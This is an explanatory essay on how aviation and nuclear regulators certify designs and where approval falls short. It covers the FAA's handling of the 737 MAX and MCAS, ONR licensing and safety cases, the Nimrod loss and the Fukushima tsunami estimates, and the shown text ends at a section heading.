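# Safety cases and certification in aviation and nuclear power: how approval works, where it fails to protect, and what follows for AI safety standards

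## What an approval is and what it claims

In safety certification, a public authority examines a hazardous product or plant before anyone may use it, and records its acceptance in a certificate or licence. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. In Great Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites. Airliner crashes and reactor accidents are rare but can kill many people, so a regulator cannot learn how safe a new design is by waiting to see how often it fails. It has to judge the design in advance from drawings, calculations, tests and written arguments. Developers, legislators and auditors are now borrowing these methods for frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable available at the time. How well the methods carry over depends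 partly on what regulators claim when they approve an aircraft or nuclear plant, which is less than the word "approved" suggests.

### The design, the factory and the single aircraft

An American airliner needs three approvals before it carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the FAA issues one when it finds that the aircraft is "properly designed and manufactured", performs properly and meets the agency's regulations and minimum standards. A production certificate, according to the US National Academies, approves the manufacturer's ability to build aircraft to the approved design. An airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. The FAA issues it when it finds that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and, after inspection, is in condition for safe operation.

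The production and airworthiness checks mainly compare an aircraft with its approved design. They can catch a missing bolt or a worn cable, but usually not a dangerous design that the factory has reproduced faithfully. Safety therefore depends heavily on the type certificate.

The eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, which contains the FAA's procedural rules, defines the "type design" as the drawings and specifications, the information on dimensions, materials and processes that determines structural strength, the mandatory maintenance limits, and any other data inspectors need to judge later aircraft of the same type. The applicant must show that this design complies with the rules, tell the FAA how it showed this, and certify compliance in a signed statement. Before presenting a part to the FAA for testing, the applicant must also establish that the part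 matches the drawings, and it may not alter the part in the meantime. The FAA then makes its own finding, though in practice the manufacturer's employees do some of this work on the FAA's behalf, under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

Manufacturers often change an approved design instead of starting from scratch, and the FAA can then amend the existing certificate. The FAA says an amended certificate typically takes three to five years, and a certificate for a new type takes five to nine. The Boeing 737 MAX, two of which later crashed, was approved through an amended certificate. Boeing applied in January 2012, and the FAA finished in March 2017.

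### Nuclear licences

Nuclear regulators approve a plant in stages, because mistakes in the foundations or the pressure vessel are very hard to correct once the plant is running. Under the traditional American process, a plant needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. A later route merges these into a combined licence, and a reactor vendor can have its design certified beforehand, separately from any site.

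The British sequence centres on the nuclear site licence. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), ONR grants this licence to a named company for a defined site. It lasts indefinitely, through construction, operation and most of the clean-up, and the company cannot transfer it. ONR typically attaches 36 standard conditions, covering matters from training and emergency arrangements to modifications and radioactive waste.

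A company can hold the licence well before it has justified building anything. When ONR grants the licence, it wants evidence that the site is suitable and that the organisation is competent to manage it. The pre-construction safety report, which justifies the start of safety-related building work, can come later. ONR keeps control through hold points, stages at which the licensee must stop until ONR gives permission to go on. Typical hold points are the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, the arrival of fuel for commissioning, and first criticality, when the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. A site licence is therefore some evidence about the company and the location, but little evidence that anyone has yet accepted the finished reactor.

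Britain also has a voluntary design approval, the generic design assessment. A full assessment has three increasingly detailed steps and ends with a Design Acceptance Confirmation, whose conclusions generally hold for ten years. Since May 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *Redesigning nuclear regulation* (2026), developers can stop after the second step or skip the process. They must still reach the equivalent of the second step before ONR will grant a site licence, and the equivalent of the third before nuclear construction begins.

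### Prescriptive and goal-setting rules

A regulator can write a prescriptive safety rule, which specifies what to build or which test to pass, or a goal-setting rule, which specifies the result and requires the operator to argue that its design achieves it. "Fit two fire extinguishers in the cabin" is prescriptive, while "make the risk from cabin fires as low as reasonably practicable" sets a goal. The second wording is close to the general duty in British law, usually shortened to ALARP, under which an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

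British nuclear regulation mainly sets goals. ONR describes most of its licence conditions as non-prescriptive, although British law also sets numerical limits on radiation doses. American regulation in both industries has relied more on detailed requirements that an inspector can check a design against item by item. The NRC has recently moved towards goals. Its Part 53 rules, in force since 29 April 2026, give applicants more freedom to choose how they demonstrate safety. Stephenson Harwood point out that the older licensing routes remain available alongside Part 53.

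No regime uses only one kind of rule. The FAA's rules for twin-engined airliners on routes far from any diversion airport include a reliability target for the whole fleet. For aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, the eCFR sets the target at 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000 engine-hours. The manufacturer must issue whatever service information airlines need to stay at or below that rate, but it can choose how to make the engine reliable.

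Under prescriptive rules, an applicant knows what it must do, and two inspectors looking at the same aircraft will mostly agree. But the people who write the rules can only cover hazards they already know about. The FAA writes "special conditions" for novel or unusual design features that existing regulations do not adequately cover, but this works only if somebody notices that a feature is novel. Goal-setting rules cope better with novelty and leave responsibility with the company that knows the plant best. However, the regulator must then judge a long technical argument from an applicant that wants approval, and it needs staff who are good enough to find the flaws.

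The choice between prescriptive and goal-setting regulation also affects who does the safety analysis. A review published by ONR found that British regulatory fees were significantly lower than American ones. The review's likely partial explanation is that prescriptive regulation shifts some of the safety analysis from the operator to the regulator. Lower fees are therefore weak evidence that goal-setting is cheaper overall, since British operators pay for that analysis themselves.

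### Where safety cases came from

Under goal-setting regulation, the operator needs to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

The British history of the safety case begins in October 1957, when a reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire and released radioactive material over the surrounding country. No outside body had licensed the reactor. Parliament responded with a licensing law, and since the early 1960s most new nuclear installations have needed a licence, for which the operator has to justify the plant's safety to inspectors. However, the Atomic Energy Authority, which had run Windscale, did not need licences for its existing reactors until the 1980s. The written justification gradually became a formal duty, which ONR's guide to safety cases now traces to three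 licence conditions. Condition 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, while conditions 14 and 15 govern how licensees produce and periodically review such cases.

The offshore oil industry adopted the method after another disaster. On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case, and British regulations then required it. The armed forces also came to use safety cases for their aircraft, with at least one very bad result.

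### Compliance and safety

When officials sign an approval, they assert roughly that named people found, on a particular date, that a described design complied with listed rules under stated assumptions. All of this can be true of a dangerous product, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a company wants to certify a small airliner with an electric heater under the cabin floor. The rules in force require a cut-out that switches the heater off at 90 °C and a 1,000-hour test run. Two engineers, Adams and Brown, study the drawings, watch the test and sign a finding of compliance in March 2020. They record one assumption, taken from the maintenance manual, that mechanics will clear dust from the heater every 200 flight hours.

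Any of five problems could kill people, and the regulator could still truthfully defend every word of the approval after the accident. Adams and Brown are good electrical engineers, but neither knows how the insulation around the heater burns. The drawings show ceramic insulation, but a supplier has since substituted a cheap foam under the same part number, so passengers board a different aircraft from the one the engineers examined. The rules limit temperature but not fumes, and the glue under the floor gives off a toxic gas at 80 °C, ten degrees below the cut-out. One airline is short of mechanics and clears the dust only every 600 hours. In 2024 another airline installs a battery pack beside the heater, which nobody considered in 2020.

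American law requires more than compliance with the rules. Under the eCFR, the FAA must also find that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, which would in principle cover the toxic glue. (The law is also more flexible in one respect, because the FAA can accept a design that misses a rule if compensating factors provide an equivalent level of safety.) But an engineer can make this wider finding only about hazards that someone has noticed. Congress has tried to bring more hazards to the FAA's attention, and the U.S. Code now requires applicants for large airliners to disclose information including any system that acts on the flight controls without a command from the crew and any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. A company that knowingly breaks this duty faces a penalty of up to $1,000,000 for each violation. The duty is a sensible remedy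 for concealment, but it can do little about hazards that the applicant hasn't thought of either.

The loss of a British military aircraft is a real example of the same gap. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2013) reported the findings of his two-year inquiry in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. Since the 1960s the design had allowed fuel to reach pipes at about 400 °C in the bottom of the fuselage. Crews and engineers had seen fuel leaks through the 1970s and 1980s and grown used to them. In 2004 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence outsourced a safety case for the aircraft, and the contractors produced a large amount of paperwork and concluded that it was safe. People had assumed this from the start because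 the Nimrod had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave blamed a culture of "paper safety" and warned that compliance gives false comfort and draws attention to the process and away from the problem. One accident cannot show how often safety cases go wrong, and his inquiry also found budget cuts, constant reorganisation and an ageing aircraft. He proposed keeping the method but making the documents shorter, writing them in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases". ONR, the regulator that relies most on safety cases, concedes in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe, since the operator must also carry out what the case requires.

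### Defence in depth and redundancy

Engineers have long known that any single safeguard may fail, and that any judgement about one may be wrong. Their main protection is defence in depth, a series of independent barriers in which each compensates if the one before it fails. ONR uses five levels, based on international standards. The right-hand column below gives an example of each from a water-cooled reactor.

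| Level | Aim | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Strong pipework with generous margins |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and stop it escalating | Instruments that reveal a small leak |
| 3 | Control faults that the design allows for | Emergency pumps that inject water after a pipe breaks |
| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond those faults | Equipment that keeps the containment building intact after fuel melts |
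| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Sheltering and evacuation |

Redundancy means that a system has more units than it needs for a task, so it can lose one and still perform. For example, two emergency pumps are redundant where one would be enough. Both pumps are at level 3, so they add nothing at levels 4 and 5.

Both ideas depend on failures being independent. If each pump fails once in 100 demands and the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if the pumps share a room, and a flood there stops both on one demand in 500, the pair fails about once in 500 demands, some twenty times as often. A third pump in the same room would hardly help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw that disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

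### The order of the work

Approval follows much the same logical order for an aircraft and a reactor. The regulator and the applicant first fix the rules. In aviation these form the certification basis, the list of rules, each as it stood on a stated date, that a particular design must meet. A nuclear plant has a design basis, the set of accidents and natural hazards that it must withstand. The applicant then grades the possible failures by the harm each would do, and uses tests and calculations to show that the worst ones are rare enough. Next it writes the argument linking this evidence to the conclusion. The regulator decides which parts of this work its own staff will check and which it will leave to others, including the applicant's employees.

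The steps overlap in practice. ONR expects a safety case at every stage of a plant's life, and accepts that an early one will consist mostly of intentions and principles, with developed evidence to follow by the time the plant operates. But the later steps still depend on the earlier ones. If nobody identifies a hazard when setting the rules or grading the failures, it will be left out of the calculations and the argument, and the checkers will have nothing about it to review.

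Work continues after approval because experience in service may reveal flaws that the approval process missed. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the holder of a type certificate must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred, including engine failures, fires caused by a system or equipment fault, and defects that interfere with normal control of the aircraft. British nuclear licensees must also review the whole safety case regularly, typically every ten years.

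## Fixing the rules and hazards a design is judged against

The certification basis of an aircraft and the design basis of a nuclear plant both depend on judgement, and the applicant usually makes the first proposal.

### Setting a certification basis

The certification basis for a large airliner normally starts with the airworthiness standards in force on the day the manufacturer applies. These standards are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA updates through numbered amendments. Fixing the date spares the manufacturer from redesigning a half-finished aircraft whenever a rule changes. But a company can't keep using old rules indefinitely by applying early. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.101 Designation of applicable regulations*, an application to change a large airliner's certificate lasts five years. If the change hasn't been approved by then, the company must apply again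 or choose a later date, no more than five years before the approval, and meet the rules in force on the new date.

The FAA then adjusts the list to suit the aircraft. Suppose a rule requires a fire extinguisher within two metres of every galley. The FAA could grant an exemption, which would let the manufacturer leave one out, or make a finding of equivalent safety, which would let it fit an automatic sprinkler instead. If the galley ovens burned hydrogen, which no rule covers, the FAA could write a special condition, a binding rule for that design alone. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) states that FAA staff, not the manufacturer's employees, must make these decisions. The US transportation secretary set up the committee to review the FAA's aircraft certification process after the two 737 MAX crashes.

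Boeing applied on 27 January 2012 to certify the MAX 8, the first MAX model, and proposed a certification basis. Boeing and the FAA then spent about three years revising it. They settled on Part 25 up to amendment 137, the latest in force when Boeing applied, and later added some newer rules on the loads from gusts and manoeuvres. These rules applied only to the parts of the aircraft that Boeing was changing and the areas those changes affected.

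### The changed product rule

That limit comes from § 21.101, which the industry calls the changed product rule. The FAA adopted the rule in June 2000 because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones, as the agency explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). The FAA wanted these modified products to meet newer rules too.

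Before applying the rule, the FAA has to decide whether the aircraft needs a new type certificate. The eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires one if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would need "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The FAA decided that the MAX's changes were not that extensive, so Boeing could amend the existing 737 certificate, which dates from December 1967.

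By default, an amended certificate requires the change and every area it affects to meet the rules in force on the application date. The company can use an older version of a rule if the FAA makes any one of three findings.

The FAA may find that the change is not significant. It must consider the change together with earlier relevant changes to the same aircraft, which makes it harder to pass off a major redesign as a series of small changes. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change, so Boeing could not use this route for the aircraft as a whole.

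The FAA may instead find that a particular area is unaffected. If a company fits new engines and leaves the galley alone, the galley can stay under the rule it originally met. In 2012 the FAA reworded the main requirement to match, replacing "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change". The new wording reflected the FAA's intention and practice both before and after 2000, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). Keeping unaffected areas under their original rules saves a lot of repeated work, but it depends on somebody correctly tracing what a change affects. For example, the effect of heavier engines on a pilot's workload in an emergency is harder to see than the extra load they put on the wing.

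Finally, an affected area can keep an older rule if the FAA finds that the newer one "would not contribute materially" to safety or "would be impractical", which is how cost comes to influence the certification basis.

Whichever route it uses, the company can't go back further than the version of the rule already in the aircraft's certificate. Boeing's starting point for the MAX was the 737-800, which the FAA approved in 1998 and which had already had to meet some newer rules. The FAA therefore didn't judge the MAX only by the rules of 1967, although areas that nobody had changed since then could still come under very old rules.

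The labels in these documents can hide important details. The Special Committee lists 12 changes that Boeing identified as significant. One of them, "system revisions", included MCAS, the flight-control software that later played a critical part in both crashes. Boeing's June 2012 paper to the FAA broke the differences down into 201 changes, 94 of them to aircraft systems, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). After the crashes, an FAA web page described the MAX as having "minor changes" from the previous generation, although the FAA had called the change significant in 2012.

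### The crew-alerting exception

Boeing used the "impractical" route so that the MAX could largely keep the old warnings and cautions that earlier 737s used to alert pilots to failures. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central display that Boeing calls an engine indicating and crew alerting system (EICAS). If several things go wrong at once, EICAS shows the faults and helps the pilots decide which to deal with first, often with sounds that vary with severity.

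The newer FAA rule requires alerts that get pilots' attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing, and a design that prevents inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. In a June 2012 presentation obtained by the House committee, Boeing accepted that the rule applied, because many of the MAX's alerts were new or revised, and that the 737's methods would not comply. A compliant system would have resembled the one on Boeing's 787 and brought considerable cost and schedule risk, as well as extra training for pilots who already flew 737s.

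The presentation proposed asking for an exception by arguing that the cost was out of proportion to the safety gain. Boeing's finance staff would help with "how to structure our cost story". Boeing would also need the support of its own employees who represented the FAA, and would have to convince the FAA that the safety improvement was "not overwhelming". An improvement can be well short of overwhelming and still be worth having. But the rule lets the FAA grant an exception for impracticality alone, and the FAA accepted Boeing's case.

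The two crashes killed 346 people. The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, cites experts who believe that EICAS might have reduced the pilots' confusion. This is plausible because multiple alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to pick the right procedure. But it is a judgement about what those crews would have done with different equipment, and the report does not test it.

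In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA from certifying new airliners from 27 December 2022 unless they had an alerting system that distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew to prioritise. Boeing's MAX 8 and MAX 9 already had their certificates, but the MAX 7 and MAX 10 did not, and Boeing was not going to get either certified in time. Congress added an exemption to a government spending bill, which became law on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline. The U.S. Code now exempts any application made before 27 December 2020.

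Congress attached two narrower requirements. Boeing must add another source of data on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a faulty reading from a single sensor could set off MCAS. It must also give pilots a way to switch off stall and overspeed warnings, which can otherwise continue when they are false. Congress's main gain from this bargain was that Boeing had to extend both improvements, at its own expense, to every MAX already in service. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* notes that many people already saw the upgrades themselves as a foregone conclusion, and AirInsight reported that Europe's regulator had made the angle-of-attack system compulsory on the MAX 10.

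The deadlines for this work run from the date the FAA approved the MAX 10, which was 20 October 2026 according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). In October 2027, the FAA must stop issuing first airworthiness certificates for any MAX whose design lacks the improvements. In October 2029, American law will forbid anyone to operate a MAX without them. Airlines could therefore be flying unmodified aircraft more than ten years after the second crash.

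The FAA had approved the MAX 7 earlier, on 3 August 2026, after requiring updates to the flight-control software and the crew-alerting system, and a redesigned engine anti-ice system (FAA, 2026). The redesign prevents the engine inlet from overheating and possibly weakening the structure around it, a problem that Boeing (2026) says flight testing had revealed. These changes did not provide the full alerting system that the 2020 Act had originally required. *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first airliner certified under the Act's full requirements, but Congress had excused it from the alerting requirement.

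### The case for and against amended certificates

The best argument for amending certificates is that parts with a long service record are often safer than new ones. If airlines have used a hydraulic pump for 20 years, engineers probably know how it fails. Re-examining it takes time that the FAA could spend on the new parts. Requiring manufacturers to recertify everything might also discourage useful improvements, because they could sell the old design unchanged at no extra cost. In 2011, an analyst estimated that a completely new airliner would cost Boeing about $10 billion and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion.

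Familiar cockpits also have safety benefits. Pilots respond to some warnings by habit, and a pilot who moves between two 737s with different alerting systems could follow the wrong habit in an emergency. But similar cockpits also save airlines money on training, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to exaggerate the safety benefit.

The Special Committee asked a wide range of experts whether a new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny of the MAX or made it safer, and reports that all of them said no. I would be cautious about their agreement if it were the only evidence.

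The experts included FAA and Boeing staff who had worked on the certification, and the committee described its approach as collaborative, not investigatory. Requiring a new certificate would also have made at least one concrete difference, because an applicant for one cannot use the changed product rule's exceptions. Boeing would have needed a compliant alerting system, an exemption, or a finding of equivalent safety. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee in 2020 that the panel's conclusion was "utterly incorrect", partly for this reason.

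A broader objection is that the rule directs attention to individual changes, while accidents often come from combinations. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, quoted by the House committee, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule and that it worked for discrete changes. But the process did not adequately address cumulative effects, systems integration or human factors, and it did not require analysis of every interaction across the aircraft. Even the Special Committee, which favoured amended certificates, wanted more attention to these problems.

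Critics can still overstate the role of the 1967 certificate. MCAS was new to the 737, and Boeing had listed it among the significant changes, so the 2012 rules applied to it. A new certificate would not by itself have corrected a bad analysis of that software, though it would probably have changed the cockpit in which the pilots had to deal with the consequences.

### The nuclear design basis

Designers of a nuclear plant list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, a loss of electrical power, an earthquake or a flood. They choose a severity for each event and show that the plant can still shut down, cool its fuel and contain radioactive material at that severity. Engineers can make a pipe break less likely by using better pipe, but they can't make earthquakes less frequent, so for natural hazards they have to decide how rare an event the plant should withstand.

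Under the British criterion, the operator designs for a natural hazard of a severity that, on cautious assumptions, has a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded in any given year. Suppose the best estimates for a coastal site are that the sea will exceed 4 m once in 100 years, 5 m once in 1,000 years and 6 m once in 10,000 years. If these estimates could easily be a metre too low, a cautious designer would use 7 m.

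Over a 60-year life, a plant has about a 0.6% chance of experiencing an event more severe than the one-in-10,000-year level. For 20 plants on separate coasts, the chance that at least one will experience such an event is about 11%. Exceeding the design basis does not necessarily cause an accident, because a good design has some margin. ONR also looks for "cliff edges", where a slightly more severe event would have much worse consequences.

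Estimating the one-in-10,000-year event is the harder problem, because a century of records has only about a 1% chance of containing one. Experts have to extend the record with geological deposits, historical accounts and computer models, and their estimate may depend heavily on where they assume large earthquakes can happen.

### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), built the first four reactors on ground about 10 m above the local sea-level datum. Estimates of the tsunami that might reach them changed as follows.

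| Date | Height | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | About 3.1 m | The 1960 Chilean tsunami, as measured at a nearby port |
| 2002 | About 5.7 m | TEPCO's revision, using a new method from Japan's civil engineering society |
| 2008 | About 15.7 m | TEPCO's internal calculation for a large earthquake off Fukushima itself |
| 11 March 2011 | About 14 to 15 m | The water that reached the area around the first four reactors |

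The original figure was based on only one recent event. The 2002 revision nearly doubled it, but the water would still have stopped more than 4 m below the main buildings, so the change probably seemed manageable. The 2008 figure, however, put the water more than 5 m above the ground the buildings stood on.

TEPCO obtained the 2008 figure by assuming that a type of earthquake known from further north could also happen off Fukushima, as a government earthquake body had warned in 2002. Its managers doubted the assumption and asked the civil engineering society to study it. They had built no new sea defences by March 2011, and a regulator too close to the industry had not required them to. The tsunami flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment together, a common-cause failure, and fuel melted in three reactors.

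The match between the 2008 calculation and the actual wave was partly luck, because the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO had modelled. TEPCO's managers could also reasonably say that experts disagreed. But watertight doors and a generator on higher ground would have cost far less than a sea wall, and would have been worth having even if the managers thought the estimate was probably wrong.

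### Recognising a basis that is too old or too narrow

A reviewer of an aircraft can start by checking the dates of the rules applied to it. Each rule older than the application should come with a reason. If the reason is that the change doesn't affect an area, the reviewer should find out who traced the effects of the change and whether they considered the crew as well as the equipment. If the reason is that meeting the newer rule is impractical, there should be an estimate of the safety lost as well as the money saved. Several exceptions in the same part of the aircraft are a warning that the part's design belongs to an earlier generation.

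Many small amendments are another warning sign, especially if nobody can say when an engineer last assessed the whole aircraft. Broad entries such as "system revisions" and assumptions about pilots carried over from an older model are also warning signs. An obviously novel design with no special conditions is suspect too, because the FAA may have fitted it into categories written for other kinds of design.

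For a natural hazard, the reviewer should compare the length of the record with the rarity of the event the plant is supposed to withstand. If each revision has raised the estimate, the next may well raise it again. The reviewer should ask for any calculations the operator has made but not adopted, and find out which scenarios the official method excludes. The reviewer should also ask what would happen if the water came a metre above the design level. An error in the estimate may not matter much if the extra water would only flood a car park, but if it would cut off all the power, the operator needs either a much better estimate or a plant that can survive if the estimate is wrong.

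## Grading failures and setting how rare each must be

After the regulator has fixed the rules for an aircraft, engineers grade each possible failure by the harm it could do, in an exercise called a functional hazard assessment. Worse failures are required to be rarer. A reading light can fail every month without endangering anybody, but a fault that pushes the nose down must be much rarer. If engineers grade a failure too low, they can do all the later work correctly and still approve a dangerous design, which is roughly what happened with the 737 MAX.

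### How engineers grade a failure

The assessment starts with the aircraft's functions rather than its parts. Engineers list what the aircraft must do, such as slow down on a runway, and then the ways each function could go wrong, which are called failure conditions. For example, the brakes might fail completely, work on one side only, or come on during take-off.

The engineers then work out how each failure condition would affect the aircraft, the pilots and everybody else on board in each phase of flight. Suppose a fault disables all the wheel brakes. Pilots who are warned during the cruise can divert to a very long runway, but if they find out only after landing on a short one, the aircraft may run off the end at speed. The fault therefore deserves a more severe grade if the pilots don't know about it.

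The table shows the four main grades and their limits from the FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A fifth grade, for failures with no effect on safety, has no limit.

| Grade | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 10⁻³ (one in 1,000) | Yes |
| Major | Much more work for the pilots, or possibly some injuries | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | Yes |
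| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to be relied on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) | Yes |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | No |

These limits apply to averages over the working life of every aircraft of the type. The FAA recognizes that the underlying data are imprecise, so it can still accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Manufacturers do not have to calculate a rate for minor conditions.

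The grade also determines how thoroughly a manufacturer must analyze a failure condition. For a major condition, the manufacturer can often rely on the good record of a similar system, or on an argument without numbers. A hazardous or catastrophic condition normally needs a detailed analysis, usually with numbers. Manufacturers must also check complex software more rigorously for design errors if its failure would be more severe. The FAA wants them to make the assessment early, while it can still influence the design, and update it as the design develops.

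### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions is based on the record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Sharing the total equally among them gives the limit for each one:

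10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The figure of 100 was assumed for convenience, without a count. An airliner with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended accident rate. The FAA first attached numbers to these grades in 1982, because designers were adding more systems whose failure could destroy an aircraft. It intended the numbers to supplement engineering judgement, and it still considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic condition is rare enough.

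The FAA calls the one-in-a-billion level "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of that type. This reasonably describes one condition, but not 100 together. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft for 3,000 hours each a year over 25 years, a total of 75 million hours. A single condition at the limit has about a 7% chance of occurring in that time. With 100 conditions at the limit, we should expect seven or eight crashes. This is pessimistic, because most conditions in a real design should be well below the limit, but a reviewer should still ask how many catastrophic conditions there are as well as whether each one passes.

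### Nuclear targets

Nuclear regulators mostly set targets for the whole plant, expressed per year. ONR uses two numbers for each kind of risk. The basic safety level is the highest risk that a new plant should normally pose, and the basic safety objective is a much lower figure that reflects modern standards. For the risk that an accident will kill a particular person living near the site, the level is one in 10,000 a year and the objective is one in a million. For an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people, the figures are one in 100,000 and one in 10 million.

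Between the two numbers, the operator has to show that it has reduced the risk to as low as reasonably practicable. This duty still applies when the risk is below the objective, but ONR's inspectors will not usually press for further reductions.

Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face from other causes. A similar goal limits the increase in their risk of fatal cancer to 0.1%. Calculating either risk means estimating how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would blow it and how many people would leave in time, so the NRC also uses a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. If 100 reactors were exactly at this benchmark, they would have one core-damage accident a century on average. Even then, most of the public might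 escape serious harm, because the containment building is meant to hold the radioactive material in.

The aviation limit of one in a billion looks 100,000 times stricter than the core damage benchmark of one in 10,000, but most of the difference comes from the units. The aviation limit covers one failure condition for one flight hour, while the benchmark covers a whole plant for a year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, has about a three-in-10,000 chance each year of crashing because of a system failure, which is three times the core damage benchmark. A target therefore needs its unit and scope stated alongside it. The comparison doesn't show that reactors are safer, because the consequences of a crash and of core damage are so different.

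### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings. Boeing found early in the design that these tended to push the nose further up when the wing was already meeting the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). At high speed, the aircraft therefore risked failing the FAA's handling rules. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a high enough reading.

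Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and it could tilt the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Test flights then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near the stall at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to cover this too. Because a stabiliser has less effect at low speed, Boeing raised the maximum movement to about 2.5 degrees.

Even this limit applied to each activation, not to the total movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position. If a pilot corrected the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel and the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. A sensor stuck at a high reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

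### Why Boeing graded the failure as major

After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, examined Boeing's hazard assessment. According to its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing graded an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS used its full authority.

The grade depended on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed they would notice the nose dropping, the controls getting heavier or the trim wheel turning beside them, then pull back and use the electric trim to correct the movement. Boeing also assumed that if the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow a memorised procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim motor and trimming by hand. Boeing used these assumptions on all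 its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. The original version would have stopped at 0.6 degrees even if the pilots did nothing, but the revised version could keep going for about nine seconds. By letting MCAS move the stabiliser further, Boeing had made the grade depend much more on how quickly the pilots responded.

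Boeing's own simulator work had given a warning of this. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a test in which a Boeing test pilot took about 10 seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. We can't estimate from one slow response how often airline pilots would be slow. But the grade is supposed to reflect what happens if the failure occurs, and the severity of this failure rose from major to catastrophic when the response took ten seconds instead of four.

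In the main simulator tests, Boeing's engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but they did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this. On a real 737, a false high reading from this sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in the simulator had to deal only with the stabiliser movement, without any false warnings. The NTSB says that Boeing wanted to measure the response to the movement regardless of its cause. That was legitimate to measure, but it was a poor basis for assuming how a crew would cope with the whole failure.

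### Why one sensor was enough

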